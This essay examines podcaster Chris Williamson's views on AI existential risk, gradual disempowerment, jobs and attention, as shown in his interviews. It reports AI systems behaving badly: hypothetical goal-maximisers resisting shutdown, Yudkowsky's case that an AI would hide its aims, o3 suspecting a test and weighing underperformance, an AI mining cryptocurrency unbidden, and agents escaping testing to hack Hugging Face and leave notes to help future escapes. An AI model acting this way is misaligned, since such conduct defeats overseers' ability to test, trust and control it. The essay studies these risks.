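# Chris Williamson's views on the existential risk from AI

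## Who Williamson is and how he came to the subject, 2017 to 2024

Chris Williamson is a British interviewer who hosts the podcast *Modern Wisdom*, where he often talks with a single guest for two hours or more. On his website he reports over a billion downloads and promises three episodes a week. Few of the guests he lists there work in technology. The list includes the endurance athlete David Goggins, the psychologist Jordan Peterson, the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman, the actor Matthew McConaughey and more than a hundred bestselling authors. He also writes a Monday newsletter and sells coaching. He approaches AI as a generalist, and it is one of dozens of subjects he covers.

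An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Some researchers think advanced AI poses one. Williamson says he has followed their argument since about 2017, five years before ChatGPT brought AI to wide public attention. He has never set out his views in one place, so readers have to gather them from interviews in which the guest does most of the talking.

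### The paperclip problem

The first worry about AI that Williamson encountered was that a very capable system might have a slightly wrong goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the standard illustration of this worry in 2003 and returned to it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom uses "superintelligence" to mean an AI far more capable than any human at almost every mental task.

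Suppose a company builds such a system to run a paperclip factory and gives it the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. At first it makes welcome improvements, such as faster machines and cheaper wire. But the goal has no stopping point. More steel means more paperclips, so a plan that secures more steel scores higher than one that doesn't. A machine that is switched off makes no paperclips, so plans that prevent anyone from switching it off also score higher. People use land and energy that could go to the factory, and they might interfere. A powerful enough system pursuing this goal would, without any malice, turn the Earth into paperclips and the equipment for making them.

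The paperclip story depends on two of Bostrom's claims. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so greater intelligence does not by itself make a system humane. The second, instrumental convergence, is that the same intermediate steps, such as staying in operation and gathering resources, help achieve very different final goals. The choice of paperclips is arbitrary, since a system calculating digits of pi would have much the same reason to acquire the world's electricity.

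Wording the goal more carefully, for example by asking for exactly a million paperclips, helps less than one would expect. Bostrom argues that a system built to make success as probable as possible can never be perfectly certain of its count. It can always gain a little more probability by counting again, building better sensors and guarding the stock, all of which takes resources.

In an interview with Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, Williamson summarised the old concern about AI as one about giving any function to "a very, very powerful agent". According to the transcript from The Singju Post (2026), he said that the outcome is probably unwelcome if the function is "even remotely slightly imprecise, or even not". He is right, and the last three words, which sound like a stumble, cover the case of an AI told to make a million paperclips, where the goal is precise but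 the outcome is still bad.

His use of "function" and "agent" also reflects the thinking of Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in the 2000s. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* gives the two men the most space in its account of that decade, when it says there was a turn towards modelling AI systems as rational agents that maximise expected value, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A chatbot trained to continue text is a less obvious example of such an agent than a paperclip maximiser, and how much of the argument applies to chatbots is disputed.

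### What he remembers

Williamson gave the fullest account of how he came to the subject in the same interview with Harris, which came out on 2 April 2026. "I read Superintelligence in 2017," he said, then corrected himself and said he had listened to it. "Reading it would have been a little bit more difficult for me," he added. Harris remarked that 2017 was early.

Later in the conversation Williamson dated his interest in AI safety to "2017, 2018" and told Harris, "You were a big part of putting me onto that." He said that next came the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, which closed in 2024, and Bostrom himself. He also named William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped to found effective altruism, a movement that looks for the causes where money and effort do the most good. The others he named were Yudkowsky; LessWrong, the discussion forum Yudkowsky founded;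 and Scott Alexander, a blogger with roots in that forum.

These people read one another and share many assumptions. All of them treat extinction by AI as a serious possibility, though they disagree about how likely it is. Williamson's list includes no prominent sceptics and nobody known mainly for building AI systems. So he learned the subject from people who were worried about it, though this doesn't show how much of their case he accepted.

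Williamson could easily have come across the alignment problem, or how to get an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend. In February 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, published *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"*, the transcript of an episode of a popular podcast. The podcast's host, the author Sam Harris (not Tristan Harris), greeted Yudkowsky as "a much requested guest". The problem had already reached the kind of audience that Williamson was about to seek.

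The credit to Tristan Harris is harder to explain, because it is hard to see how he could have introduced anyone to the paperclip argument in 2017. In the same interview, Harris said he turned to AI in January 2023, when people inside the leading AI companies called him to say that the race between the companies was out of control. Before that his cause was social media, and he said that others had worked on alignment "long before I got into this".

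Harris could have given him a smaller version of the same thought. The designers of a social network choose something to maximise, such as time spent on the screen, that is not quite what the users would choose for themselves, and the product gets better and better at the wrong thing. Williamson came close to drawing the connection himself. He described Harris's early work as concern about "a misalignment of technology" with human flourishing, and called the step from there to worrying about AI "a natural progression". He was talking about Harris's path, but the description fits his own at least as well. He may also have just been gracious to a guest.

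The Light Phone episode supports the first reading. Williamson told Harris that "the 7th or the 8th" episode of *Modern Wisdom*, in 2018, existed because of Harris's influence. The guest was Kai Wei, whose company makes a phone with very few functions. The episode's page on Williamson's site, *Can More Technology Reduce Smartphone Addiction?*, numbers it 10 and opens with "I continue our journey into the world of smartphone addiction", so he had taken up the theme before. The page says the episode includes advice about phones at the dinner table and a defence of boredom as a source of ideas, and it does not mention AI.

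In 2026 he talked about attention and extinction together. Straight after the Light Phone story he said "So I've been concerned", gave the 2017 date for *Superintelligence*, a book about the possible end of the human race, and then went back to how he feels when he spends too long on social media. He seems to have come to both subjects as parts of one complaint, that people build technology which works against them.

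Williamson gave this account from memory, nine years later. His mistake about the episode number is trivial, but a second slip in the same interview is a little more telling. Harris brought up a clip in which the investor Peter Thiel hesitates over whether the human race should endure, and Williamson objected that the hesitation made sense in context. After they played the clip, he conceded, "I may have misremembered." Neither slip concerns the 2017 date, and an error of a year would hardly matter. But it is flattering to have been early, which could color his memory, and the date alone doesn't show how worried he was at the time.

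### What he published at the time

Firmer evidence dates from 8 October 2020, when Modern Wisdom (2020) released an episode with Mara Cortona, director of the Astropolitics Institute. In the episode notes, "Poorly aligned Artificial General Intelligence" comes first in a list of dangers, ahead of biotechnology. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do the full range of human mental work.) According to the notes, such risks are "significantly more dangerous than global warming or the 2020 election" and get far less attention.

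That is a strong ranking, made two years before ChatGPT, and the complaint about neglect is a typical effective altruist argument. The notes may not reflect Williamson's own view, though. They are unsigned, and although their closing lines invite listeners to "message me", which suggests that he wrote or at least approved them, notes like these are meant to promote an episode and often repeat the guest's thesis.

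The notes attribute to "the smartest minds in the world of existential risk" a 1 in 3 chance that humanity survives the next century, which implies a 2 in 3 chance of catastrophe. The best-known estimate of the risk that year was much lower. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at 1 in 6. The notes give no source for their figure, and it may be a 1 in 3 risk of disaster misreported as a 1 in 3 chance of survival. Either way, it is poor evidence of what Williamson himself thought the odds were.

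His conversation with Daniel Schmachtenberger, episode 179, shows more of Williamson's own angle. Schmachtenberger studies the collapse of civilisations and works on preventing global catastrophes. Williamson wrote in *Reality, Meaning & Self-Development* that he wanted to find out where self-development and "maximising personal agency" fit into his guest's perspective, and he asked what an individual should do with knowledge of such risks. That focus suits the host of a self-improvement show, but it means that an episode with an expert on catastrophe may not contain much about the subject.

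He has also interviewed Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI and has long warned about losing control of it. When Harris cited Russell in 2026, Williamson interjected, "He's been on the show." He did not say in that exchange when the interview took place or whether Russell had persuaded him.

The early material makes it fairly safe to say that Williamson knew the argument long before most of his audience did and thought it deserved airtime. In that material, he gives no probability of his own and does not forecast when AGI might arrive.

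### Why a question is weak evidence

Much of what Williamson has said about AI takes the form of questions, which are not reliable evidence of his opinions. For example, after Harris argued that AI companies are increasing humanity's power without increasing its wisdom, Williamson asked, "Why can't wisdom be programmed too?"

Quoted alone, that line makes him look like an optimist who expects engineers to solve the problem with code. In the conversation, it raised an objection that many listeners would have had, and Harris answered that wisdom lies in how people choose to design a technology, for example in whether videos play automatically. The question shows only that Williamson thought it worth asking. He did not defend the idea it implied, and he went on to restate Harris's answer in his own words.

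Restatements need the same care, because they are phrased like assertions. Williamson was speaking for himself when he said that he had been interested in AI safety since 2017 or 2018. A few sentences later, he said "What you're suggesting is" and then restated Harris's opinion that things could turn out badly even if the AI does what its makers intend. Quoting the restatement without those opening words would attribute Harris's opinion to Williamson.

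Even a transcript with speaker names can attribute words to the wrong person. The Singju Post's transcript puts "This is a long hesitation" under Williamson's name, but the line comes from the Thiel clip the two men played. The speaker is Ross Douthat, the *New York Times* columnist who was interviewing Thiel.

### Episodes on AI and neighbouring subjects

This list is incomplete. It leaves out, among others, his 2025 interviews on catastrophe, and two of its entries have no firm date.

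- **2018, by his recollection:** Kai Wei on the Light Phone (number 10), about attention and not about AI.
- **Undated:** Daniel Schmachtenberger (number 179), on self-development, with a guest who works on catastrophic risk.
- **8 October 2020:** Mara Cortona, on existential risks, with misaligned AGI among them.
- **Undated, before April 2026:** Stuart Russell.
- **Early 2026:** Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about concentration, on productivity, attention and AI. Williamson placed it "a couple of weeks" before he recorded with Harris.
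- **2 April 2026:** Tristan Harris, on the race to build AGI and the loss of human control. StationLM's *AI Expert Warns* (2026) lists it as number 1079, at 128 minutes.

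## Whether he finds the case for catastrophe persuasive

Williamson treats a catastrophe caused by AI as a real possibility, and he has his own explanations of why people might not see it coming. But he has also doubted that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will become powerful enough to cause one. He expresses both views most clearly in his April 2026 interview with Tristan Harris, which came five months after he interviewed someone far more certain of catastrophe.

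### Yudkowsky's case

On 25 October 2025 *Modern Wisdom* released episode 1011, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that superintelligence would kill everyone. The episode's title, "Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All", is the subtitle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Yudkowsky had just published with Nate Soares, so it does not show that Williamson agrees. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die*, the two men began by researching alignment and concluded that nobody really knows how to achieve it.

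The argument, outlined in Spoken Goods' *#1011* (2025), begins with how companies make these systems. Engineers train a modern AI with a procedure called gradient descent, which gradually adjusts billions of numbers inside the model so that its output scores better, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They can inspect the finished numbers but can't tell from them what the system will pursue. Yudkowsky therefore says that companies "grow" AIs, and he doubts that they can grow one that cares about people. Like Bostrom, he doesn't expect greater intelligence to make an AI care.

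A very capable system without that concern could kill people in several ways. It could build factories and power plants until their waste heat made the Earth uninhabitable. It could use human bodies as fuel or raw material. It could also kill people as a precaution, since they have nuclear weapons and might build a rival AI.

The case for catastrophe depends largely on the claim that humanity gets only one attempt at aligning a superintelligence. When early aviators crashed, others learned from the wreckage. Yudkowsky accepts that researchers could solve alignment with unlimited retries, but he thinks the first failure with a superintelligence would leave nobody to try again.

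A critic can reply that AI improves gradually, so developers will see many small failures before a fatal one. According to Shortform's *#1011* (2025), Yudkowsky answers that a system that still depends on humans would avoid doing anything that made them shut it off. The small failures would then stop just as they became most informative. This answer assumes that the system learns to hide its aims before it reveals them. An AI that tried to escape too early and failed would give its developers the warning they need.

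It is hard to establish how much of this Williamson accepted. In *foyle's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, foyle praised him for "keeping things on track", but this is a compliment to his interviewing and is little evidence of his beliefs. The thread also contains quotations that an AI extracted from the transcript. In one, somebody pictures people dancing through a daisy field, delighted with the personal coach in their pocket, towards "a huge cliff that descends into eternity". The quotations are unattributed, so the line could be either man's. Williamson used much the same image when he talked to Harris.

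### A disaster without smoke

He asked Harris whether AI was "a strange kind of existential risk", one where "everything is almost good and getting better" until it falls off a cliff. He said that climate change gives early warning through smoke in the sky, rising seas and animal extinctions, and that smallpox begins with small outbreaks, which people try to contain before they spread. He thought AI was likely to keep improving efficiency, quality of life and GDP "until some moment where things go badly".

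This passage is a question in StationLM's transcript, but Williamson supplied the comparison and the reasoning himself, before Harris had made the point, so it is fair to count the argument as his, though a tentative one.

Harris agreed that AI was unusual in this way. He credited the physicist Max Tegmark with the remark that the view gets better and better right before you go off the cliff, citing new cancer drugs and better coding tools. But a moment later he implied that there are early signs, comparing AI to an asteroid whose gravity people can feel before it lands. His examples were deepfakes, apps that generate fake nudes, and lost jobs.

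Williamson overstated his case if he meant that no other existential risk works like this. A nuclear arsenal causes people little daily discomfort, and a laboratory could be curing diseases until the week it released a lethal virus.

Earlier in the conversation, Harris had also told him about a warning sign. Researchers at the Chinese technology company Alibaba had traced a burst of security alerts to their own training servers, where an AI had diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency without being asked to. It seems to have been Williamson who called that story "fucking terrifying".

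So AI does give signs, but they reach researchers, while most users see only the benefits. Williamson came close to saying this later, when he compared AI with social media. People who scroll for hours can tell that it is making them feel worse, he said, whereas few people find AI "that net negative". He could easily keep social media off his phone, but ChatGPT was too useful to give up. Harris agreed about the present experience but replied that it didn't rule out a bad outcome.

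Yudkowsky's explanation for the lack of warning signs is more worrying. Careful testing could still reveal the danger if people relax only because AI is useful, but passing a test proves much less if a system behaves well to avoid losing its chance to act. Harris offered some evidence that this can happen. OpenAI's model o3 had concluded in its written reasoning that it was probably being tested and that OpenAI might withhold it if it scored too well.

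### Why people don't believe it

Harris likened this sort of behaviour to HAL 9000, the rogue computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and said that people had seen this movie before. Williamson thought such movies had done harm. He compared them to COVID, which he thought had made people sceptical about how much damage a serious pandemic could do, so that they would respond badly to the next one. He called COVID a "bad vaccine" because it protected people against belief in the danger and not against the disease. Likewise, he said, films about dangerous computers "didn't warn people" and instead led them to assume that any such story was overblown.

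Harris answered a slightly different claim, the sceptics' charge that he and Williamson were "the dupes". He asked listeners to consider whether the incidents had really happened, and denied that he was frightening people for money. That is a reasonable reply to a sceptic, but it did not address Williamson's explanation of why sceptics doubt the danger.

He mentioned a counterexample soon afterwards, while making another point. He credited *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, with helping to bring about the first arms control talks between the United States and the Soviet Union, but those talks began in 1969. Still, Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary that the film had left him "greatly depressed", so fiction can evidently alarm a president. It may be more effective when people already know the danger is real. Viewers in 1983 knew that nuclear missiles existed, while HAL's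 first audience had never used a computer that could hold a conversation.

Williamson had a similar complaint about the paperclip story. He remembered much of *Superintelligence* and the discussion around it as advice on how to raise the subject without sounding like "the insane person at Thanksgiving dinner". He said the paperclip example did make people sound insane, and that it became a way to damage the reputation of anyone who used it.

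The best evidence that Williamson accepts at least part of the case for catastrophe is that he wondered why others dismiss the warning. People who wonder this usually think the warning has some merit. He was much less sure what to do about it, and told Harris, "It's very difficult to work out what the appropriate response is."

Near the end they watched the trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary that Harris helped bring about, in which one speaker fears the "abrupt extermination" of humanity. Williamson had seen the trailer before, but he said it affected him differently after the conversation and that he now understood "more of what's implied".

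He closed the interview by telling Harris, "You're terrifying, but I'm glad that you're in the world now." Harris had plainly frightened him, and he was glad someone was giving the warning, but the remark doesn't commit him to a particular scenario. Much of what Harris had described was a gradual loss of human control, not extermination. Hosts also tend to be kind to guests at the end of a two-hour interview.

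### Whether language models are levelling off

Williamson's main doubt was whether language models could lead to AGI. He told Harris that they "seem to be maybe asymptoting out", meaning that their progress was flattening towards a ceiling, and asked whether AGI would instead take "an entire new architecture".

Cal Newport had made the same two points on *Modern Wisdom* on 5 March 2026, in episode 1067. According to StationLM's *#1067* (2026), he argued that the gains from scaling up language models had levelled off and that further progress would need new architectures. Williamson mentioned the interview to Harris, so he may well have taken the doubt from it. He could also have met it elsewhere; Harris associated a similar view with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models.

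Newport's case draws on a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, who found that language models improve predictably as developers make them bigger. The improvement follows a power law, with each tenfold increase in computing power cutting the standard measure of a model's prediction error by about 11%. Each further improvement of that size therefore takes more computing power than the last, even when nothing has gone wrong.

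After GPT-4, Newport argued, size stopped repaying the expense:

- OpenAI's Project Orion brought diminishing returns.
- Meta held back an enormous model because it was only marginally better than the one before.
- xAI's Grok gained little from the huge Colossus data centre.

Companies turned instead to fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and to raising their benchmark scores. Newport expects thousands of specialised AI products rather than a single AGI.

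Newport had already rejected the case for extinction. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, he quoted Yudkowsky's comparison of humanity to an ant heap on the site of a skyscraper, whose builders have nothing against ants. In *The Case Against Superintelligence*, an episode of his own podcast, he answered "No, not at all" to the question of whether Yudkowsky had persuaded him to be more afraid. Within five months, Williamson had given a platform to both Yudkowsky and Newport, one of Yudkowsky's firmest critics.

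Harris said he wasn't the best person to judge whether language models would level off. But he pointed out that AI was writing 90% of the code at Anthropic, and he believed the companies planned to have AI improve itself within a year.

Tests of what the models can do are evidence against Williamson's view. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task can take a skilled human before the model's success rate falls to 50%. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), METR found that the time horizon of the best models, on mostly software tasks, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If progress were levelling off, the doubling time would lengthen, but METR's later estimates of the recent doubling time were shorter than seven months.

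Newport's narrower claim could still be true. METR measures what models can do, not what caused the improvement, so bigger models may have brought disappointing returns while other kinds of training compensated. Williamson's version was about "what they can do", and METR's results directly contradict it, at least for software. The results don't settle whether language models can become AGI, which would have to handle much more than software.

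Even a real plateau would do little to answer Yudkowsky. According to Spoken Goods, he thinks more scaling might be enough to produce superintelligence, or it might take one more breakthrough as large as deep learning, and nobody can predict when that will come. He cites the physicist Enrico Fermi, who thought a nuclear chain reaction was much further off than it turned out to be. Williamson doesn't seem to have taken much comfort from the plateau either. Later in the Harris interview, he suggested that a processor the size of the room they were in "might be able to bootload AGI in future".

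### The debate of August 2026

Williamson returned to the subject in July 2026, when he interviewed the journalist Robert Wright for episode 1122. Shortform's *Is AI The Next Stage Of Human Evolution?* lists cyber threats and bioweapons among the dangers they discussed. By mid-August he had also hosted a panel debate titled "We're Due For A Chernobyl Event", presumably meaning a disaster bad enough to change people's minds about AI but short of an existential catastrophe.

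Some panellists compared a recent attack by AI agents to the fall of Bear Stearns in 2008, according to Summify's *AI DEBATE*, a machine-written summary. The agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, after OpenAI failed to contain them during testing (Frazier, Salib and Patja, 2026, *Peter Salib on the Legal and Policy Ramifications*). Bear Stearns, an investment bank, failed six months before the worst of the financial crisis, so the comparison implies that the attack was a warning of something larger.

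The panellists also discussed how the AI had set up decoys and left notes to help future versions of itself escape. They spoke before METR published its own investigation on 26 August. CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework* includes that investigation in its reading list.

Summify reports no reaction from Williamson to the attack, but the attack is relevant to what he had told Harris in April. An AI that breaks out of a test and attacks an outside company is a fair equivalent of smoke in the sky. The attack doesn't refute his point about ordinary users, because most of them would have noticed no change in their chatbots that day.

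The debate also covered p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. According to Summify, "the host" objected that "doom" can mean anything from the collapse of civilisation to total annihilation, and that both sides use the number to attack each other. If the attribution is right, it fits the Harris interview, in which Williamson gave no probability of his own. But a machine-written summary of a conversation among several people is weak evidence of who said what.

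The objection about what p(doom) means is a good one. Suppose a forecaster gives extinction a 5% chance, a permanent loss of human control a further 10%, and a collapse from which humanity recovers a further 15%. Her p(doom) is 5%, 15% or 30%, depending on how many of these outcomes she counts as doom. The conditions attached to an estimate cause as much confusion. Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom applies only if somebody builds a superintelligence with something like current methods. Someone who agreed with him about the result, but thought there was only a 40% chance of anyone building one, would put the risk from superintelligence at about 40%.

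A vague estimate can still be good enough to act on. Estimates in the debate ranged from 2% to 50%, and one view raised was that anything above 1% is intolerable. By that standard, even the lowest estimate is too high, unless it includes disasters from which humanity would recover.

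## What he expects AI to do to work, thinking and purpose

In his interview with Harris, Williamson recalled the paperclip worry, then suggested that on Harris's account people lose out "even if this goes right". Harris agreed. His best case was an AI that does what its owners ask so well that they stop needing anybody else.

### Losing control without a takeover

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human control as people hand more and more decisions to AI, without any sudden takeover. Jan Kulveit and colleagues set out the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), and Harris explained it to Williamson with the example of a board comparing its chief executive with an AI that has studied the whole history of business and can take in far more information. If the board considers only which would earn the company more, the AI gets the job. Competitors then have to do the same or fall behind.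 Generals and presidents face the same temptation. Each replacement may look sensible, and nobody ever decides that humans should stop running things, but people end up depending on systems whose reasoning they can't check.

The intelligence curse is an argument about what governments would do next. Harris credited it to Luke Drago, who wrote the essays of that name with Rudolf Laine. It borrows from the resource curse, which FLI Podcast's *Confronting the Intelligence Curse* defines as an elite staying in power by controlling a country's resources instead of investing in its people. Harris's examples were Venezuela and Sudan. A state that depends on oil revenue gains more from a new well than from a new school. If AI data centres replaced oil as the source of revenue, the government would have little financial reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated.

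Drago adds that people's ability to produce something of value is a large part of their bargaining power, and he thinks democracy depends on it. Harris gave the example of trade unions, which could win better pay because factories needed workers.

Williamson explained some of the mechanism himself. He said governments had to look after people because people were the economic engine, and the young helped to support the old, who have pensions. But he introduced the conclusion with "Your position is", attributing it to Harris.

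His mention of pensions points to a weakness in the argument. Pensioners produce little, yet pensions are among the largest budget items in most rich democracies, because pensioners vote and other people expect to become pensioners. Drago could answer that workers' taxes pay for those pensions and that pensioners earned them by working, neither of which would be true of a generation that never had jobs.

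Norway is another case that doesn't fit the resource curse neatly. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it put much of the money into a public fund that Harris himself held up as a model. The curse isn't automatic, and much depends on whether a country's institutions would stay as strong as Norway's once most of its voters had stopped earning.

### Who would buy anything?

Williamson tested Harris's argument with two questions about money. He first said that increases in GDP are "almost always a universal good thing". Someone, probably Harris (StationLM's transcript has no speaker names), replied that they had been, when humans produced the growth and the benefits came back to humans.

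Williamson then asked where the revenue would come from if a handful of companies took all of it and nobody else had an income. Harris called it a good question and said he didn't know. When Williamson asked whether the economy would grind to a halt, Harris thought something like that would happen.

It doesn't have to, because spending can come from income other than wages. Suppose an economy produces goods worth 100, of which 60 goes to workers and 40 to owners. Automation raises output to 150 and cuts wages to 10, so the owners now receive 140. Shops that sell to workers go bankrupt. But if the owners spend their 140 on new data centres, yachts and rockets, total spending is 150 and GDP has risen by half. The economy stalls only if the owners spend and invest too little of what they receive.

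Harris came close to this answer later in the interview, when he described a "zombie form" of output in which AI keeps producing although there may be no humans left. That is bleaker than a halt in output, because companies that don't need customers with wages have no selfish reason to keep people in work.

Williamson did not say that he expected any of this, but he did not dispute it either. Later, when talking about governments with surveillance powers, he said that those who get most of the power almost never give it back. That generalisation supports one of Harris's premises. If it is also true of wealth, it would be unwise to count on the owners of AI to share theirs.

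### What has happened to jobs so far

Williamson said that on the way to a world without wages, "fewer people have incomes and fewer people have jobs". He was following Harris's scenario and gave no date or number. Evidence from 2026 shows some movement in that direction, mostly among young people.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In France, the Banque de France (October 2026) reported in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that total headcount had not discernibly fallen. In Canada, Head Topics (November 2026) reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* that youth hiring had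 also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else was at least partly responsible.

The American and French results resemble what Drago calls pyramid replacement, in which AI takes over an office's junior work first and then moves up the hierarchy. If that is happening, it affects the link Williamson described, in which people entering the workforce support those who have left it.

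His point about growth coming back to people can also be checked against income data. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (International Business Times, December 2026) puts pay and benefits at 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. The share for the full year is on course to be below half for the first time since records began in 1929. Harris predicted a decline, but the share was falling long before ChatGPT, and at about half of all income it is still far from zero.

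In episode 979, on 11 August 2025, Williamson discussed jobs with Dwarkesh Patel, who is known for long interviews with AI researchers. The machine-written summary, *AI Safety, The China Problem, LLMs & Job Displacement*, does not name the speakers, so it can't be used to establish what Williamson thought. Its main argument about work, evidently Patel's, is that human workers are valuable because they build up context and learn from their mistakes. A self-driving car does not learn from being told off, so a person has to relabel the data. On this argument, even existing models would be hard to turn into anything like human labour.

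By the same argument, disruption would be much greater if AI did learn on the job, because a company could copy what one AI worker had learned to all the others. Patel's view is therefore consistent with most people still having jobs, but it doesn't guarantee that this will last.

The August 2026 debate covered another obstacle to automation, laws that protect jobs. According to Summify, the panel discussed about 1.5 million American jobs with this protection, including those of petrol station attendants in New Jersey. That is roughly 1% of all American jobs, so such laws would have to spread widely to make much difference.

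### Sloppy work and weaker thinking

In *The collapse of modern attention (and how to get it back)* (2026), his Modern Wisdom interview with Cal Newport, Williamson said that AI was increasing the pace of output at work but "almost certainly" reducing its quality. It seemed to him a "huge force multiplier" for bad habits that offices already had, such as constant messaging and a preference for quantity, helping people to produce more and think less.

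Newport cited Microsoft data for 2025 showing that workers switched to a communication tool once every two minutes on average. He said it takes 10 to 20 minutes to turn one's full attention to a new abstract task. Use of programs such as Word rose noticeably on Saturday and Sunday mornings, apparently because people had put off their real work until nobody was messaging them.

Newport argued that exhausted workers can't face a blank page, and a chatbot spares them the hardest thinking. The result is often "work slop", meaning reports, emails and slides that take little time to make but are so poor that they create more work for everyone else. He blamed AI less than the way people already worked. Williamson called it a one-two punch, because constant switching had already weakened people's ability to get past their initial resistance to hard thinking when AI gave them a way to avoid it.

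He saw an opportunity in this. He said quantity was easier to achieve than ever, so quality would be rarer, and people who didn't need to rely on AI would have an advantage. Newport advised listeners to welcome mental strain as a weightlifter welcomes muscle burn, and Williamson said he really agreed.

That is natural advice for a self-improvement show, but it is in tension with what Harris told him a few weeks later. If an AI can do a chief executive's job better than the chief executive, being able to concentrate won't protect a junior analyst. Both views can be right at different times, since careful human work can gain value while AI's output is shoddy and lose it as the models improve. Even in the meantime, young people need somewhere to build their skills, and companies that give beginners' tasks to AI take away that practice.

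Williamson also worried about AI's effect on the mind. When Harris described students cheating with ChatGPT and people asking it how to approach someone across a room, Williamson supplied the phrase "crumbling cognition". He had also read out a report that language models trained on months of viral Twitter posts got 23% worse at reasoning. He compared this with his own experience of cutting down on social media, which he said had improved his writing, sleep and attention. But the effect of training a model to imitate bad text is weak evidence of how reading that text affects a person, and his own experiment did not involve giving up chatbots.

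Nataliya Kosmyna of the MIT Media Lab offers more direct evidence. In StarTalk's *Your Brain on ChatGPT with Nataliya Kosmyna*, she describes comparing students who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with Google or with no help. The ChatGPT group showed the least functional connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is coordinated. This may mean only that they were making less effort at the time, as someone using a calculator does. To find out whether the effect lasted, Kosmyna had some students swap methods, and those who gave up ChatGPT showed signs of lower engagement. But only 18 of the 54 students came back for that session, too few to establish lasting harm.

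How people use a chatbot probably matters too. The Patel episode covered the temptation to stop memorising things. One suggestion was to use the chatbot as a Socratic tutor that asks questions until the learner works out the answer, which preserves the strain that Newport recommends.

### AI companions

Williamson was more willing to defend AI companionship. When Harris brought up Mark Zuckerberg's suggestion that AI friends could help people who have only two or three close relationships, Williamson asked whether that was such a bad thing in the world as it is, though he conceded that it was "an artificial solution to an artificial problem".

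Harris interrupted to say that Zuckerberg had created the problem. He argued that the screen time social media companies try to maximise is largely time alone. He compared Meta to a company that causes cancer on one side of its balance sheet and sells the treatment on the other.

Williamson replied by citing weight-loss drugs such as Wegovy, which he called an artificial solution to an artificial food landscape. He didn't expect any social media company to give up infinite scroll voluntarily. He therefore argued, on practical grounds, that if nobody is going to remove the cause of loneliness, something that treats it may be worth having.

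Harris's objection is a good reason to distrust the seller, but it doesn't show that the product fails, because a company that helped make people lonely could still sell something that helped them. The trouble with the comparison is that Wegovy reduces appetite, and its maker had to show that it worked before selling it. In one large trial, people taking it lost about 15% of their body weight in 68 weeks. A companion app that makes money from engagement does better when its users keep coming back, even if they see less of other people as a result. To match Wegovy, it would have to leave them with more friends and less need of the app.

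The Patel episode included a related concern that chatbots would become indulgent therapists unless companies made them firmer with users. The summary doesn't make clear which of the two men raised it.

### Purpose without work

Williamson asked Harris how a jobless economy would pay for itself. He didn't ask what people would do all day, though Harris had mentioned the hope that everyone would live on a universal basic income and become painters and poets.

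The subject came up in the August 2026 debate. BigSpeak's *Tune in to Modern Wisdom to Catch AI Expert Zack Kass* (2026) lists the panel as Kass, who advises companies on AI, the astrophysicist Liv Boeree and the writer and producer Aric Floyd. Summify credits the panel, not Williamson, with a warning about "identity displacement", the loss of the purpose people get from their jobs. The panel called finding a new purpose the hardest part of the transition. They also discussed a 1930 essay by the economist John Maynard Keynes, who thought technology would solve scarcity and leave people with the problem of how to use their freedom.

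In *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, Scripter (2026) notes the common reply that people can find the benefits of work elsewhere, often in better activities. A retired teacher may get as much from a choir as she did from a classroom. This is less help to a 45-year-old teacher who has just lost her job, while most of her friends still have theirs and her neighbours still ask what she does.

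Williamson came closest to this subject in the Newport interview, where his comments suggest that many jobs give people less purpose than the panel feared they would lose. He said an athlete knows what the training, sleep and diet are for because performance is easy to measure. Most office workers have no such measure, and he thought they had "forgotten what they're there for". But he was complaining about meetings and Slack messages, and his remedy was to do the job better.

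## What he thinks should be done, and his ties to AI companies

Williamson's advice about distraction and sloppy work is for individuals. He doesn't think individuals can restrain the race to build AGI, and he doesn't expect companies or single countries to either. "This has to come top down," he told Harris, according to The Singju Post. But he raised serious doubts about whether a ban would work.

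### The argument from incentives

Williamson argued that users, companies and governments each have a reason not to hold back on AI. People enjoy using it. Companies earn money from it, and any that slowed down would lose ground to the others. Governments like the revenue and don't want their countries to fall behind. He said that because these incentives all "align in the same direction", restraint has to come from above them.

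He had reasoned the same way about social media earlier in the interview. Harris said it would take a rule to stop videos from playing automatically, and Williamson explained that a company that didn't use autoplay would "get beaten by the one that does."

This is a coordination problem, in which everyone would gain from restraint but anyone who holds back alone loses. Suppose two AI companies each gain 3 if both are careful and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gains 4 and the careful one gains nothing. Each company gains more by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 1.

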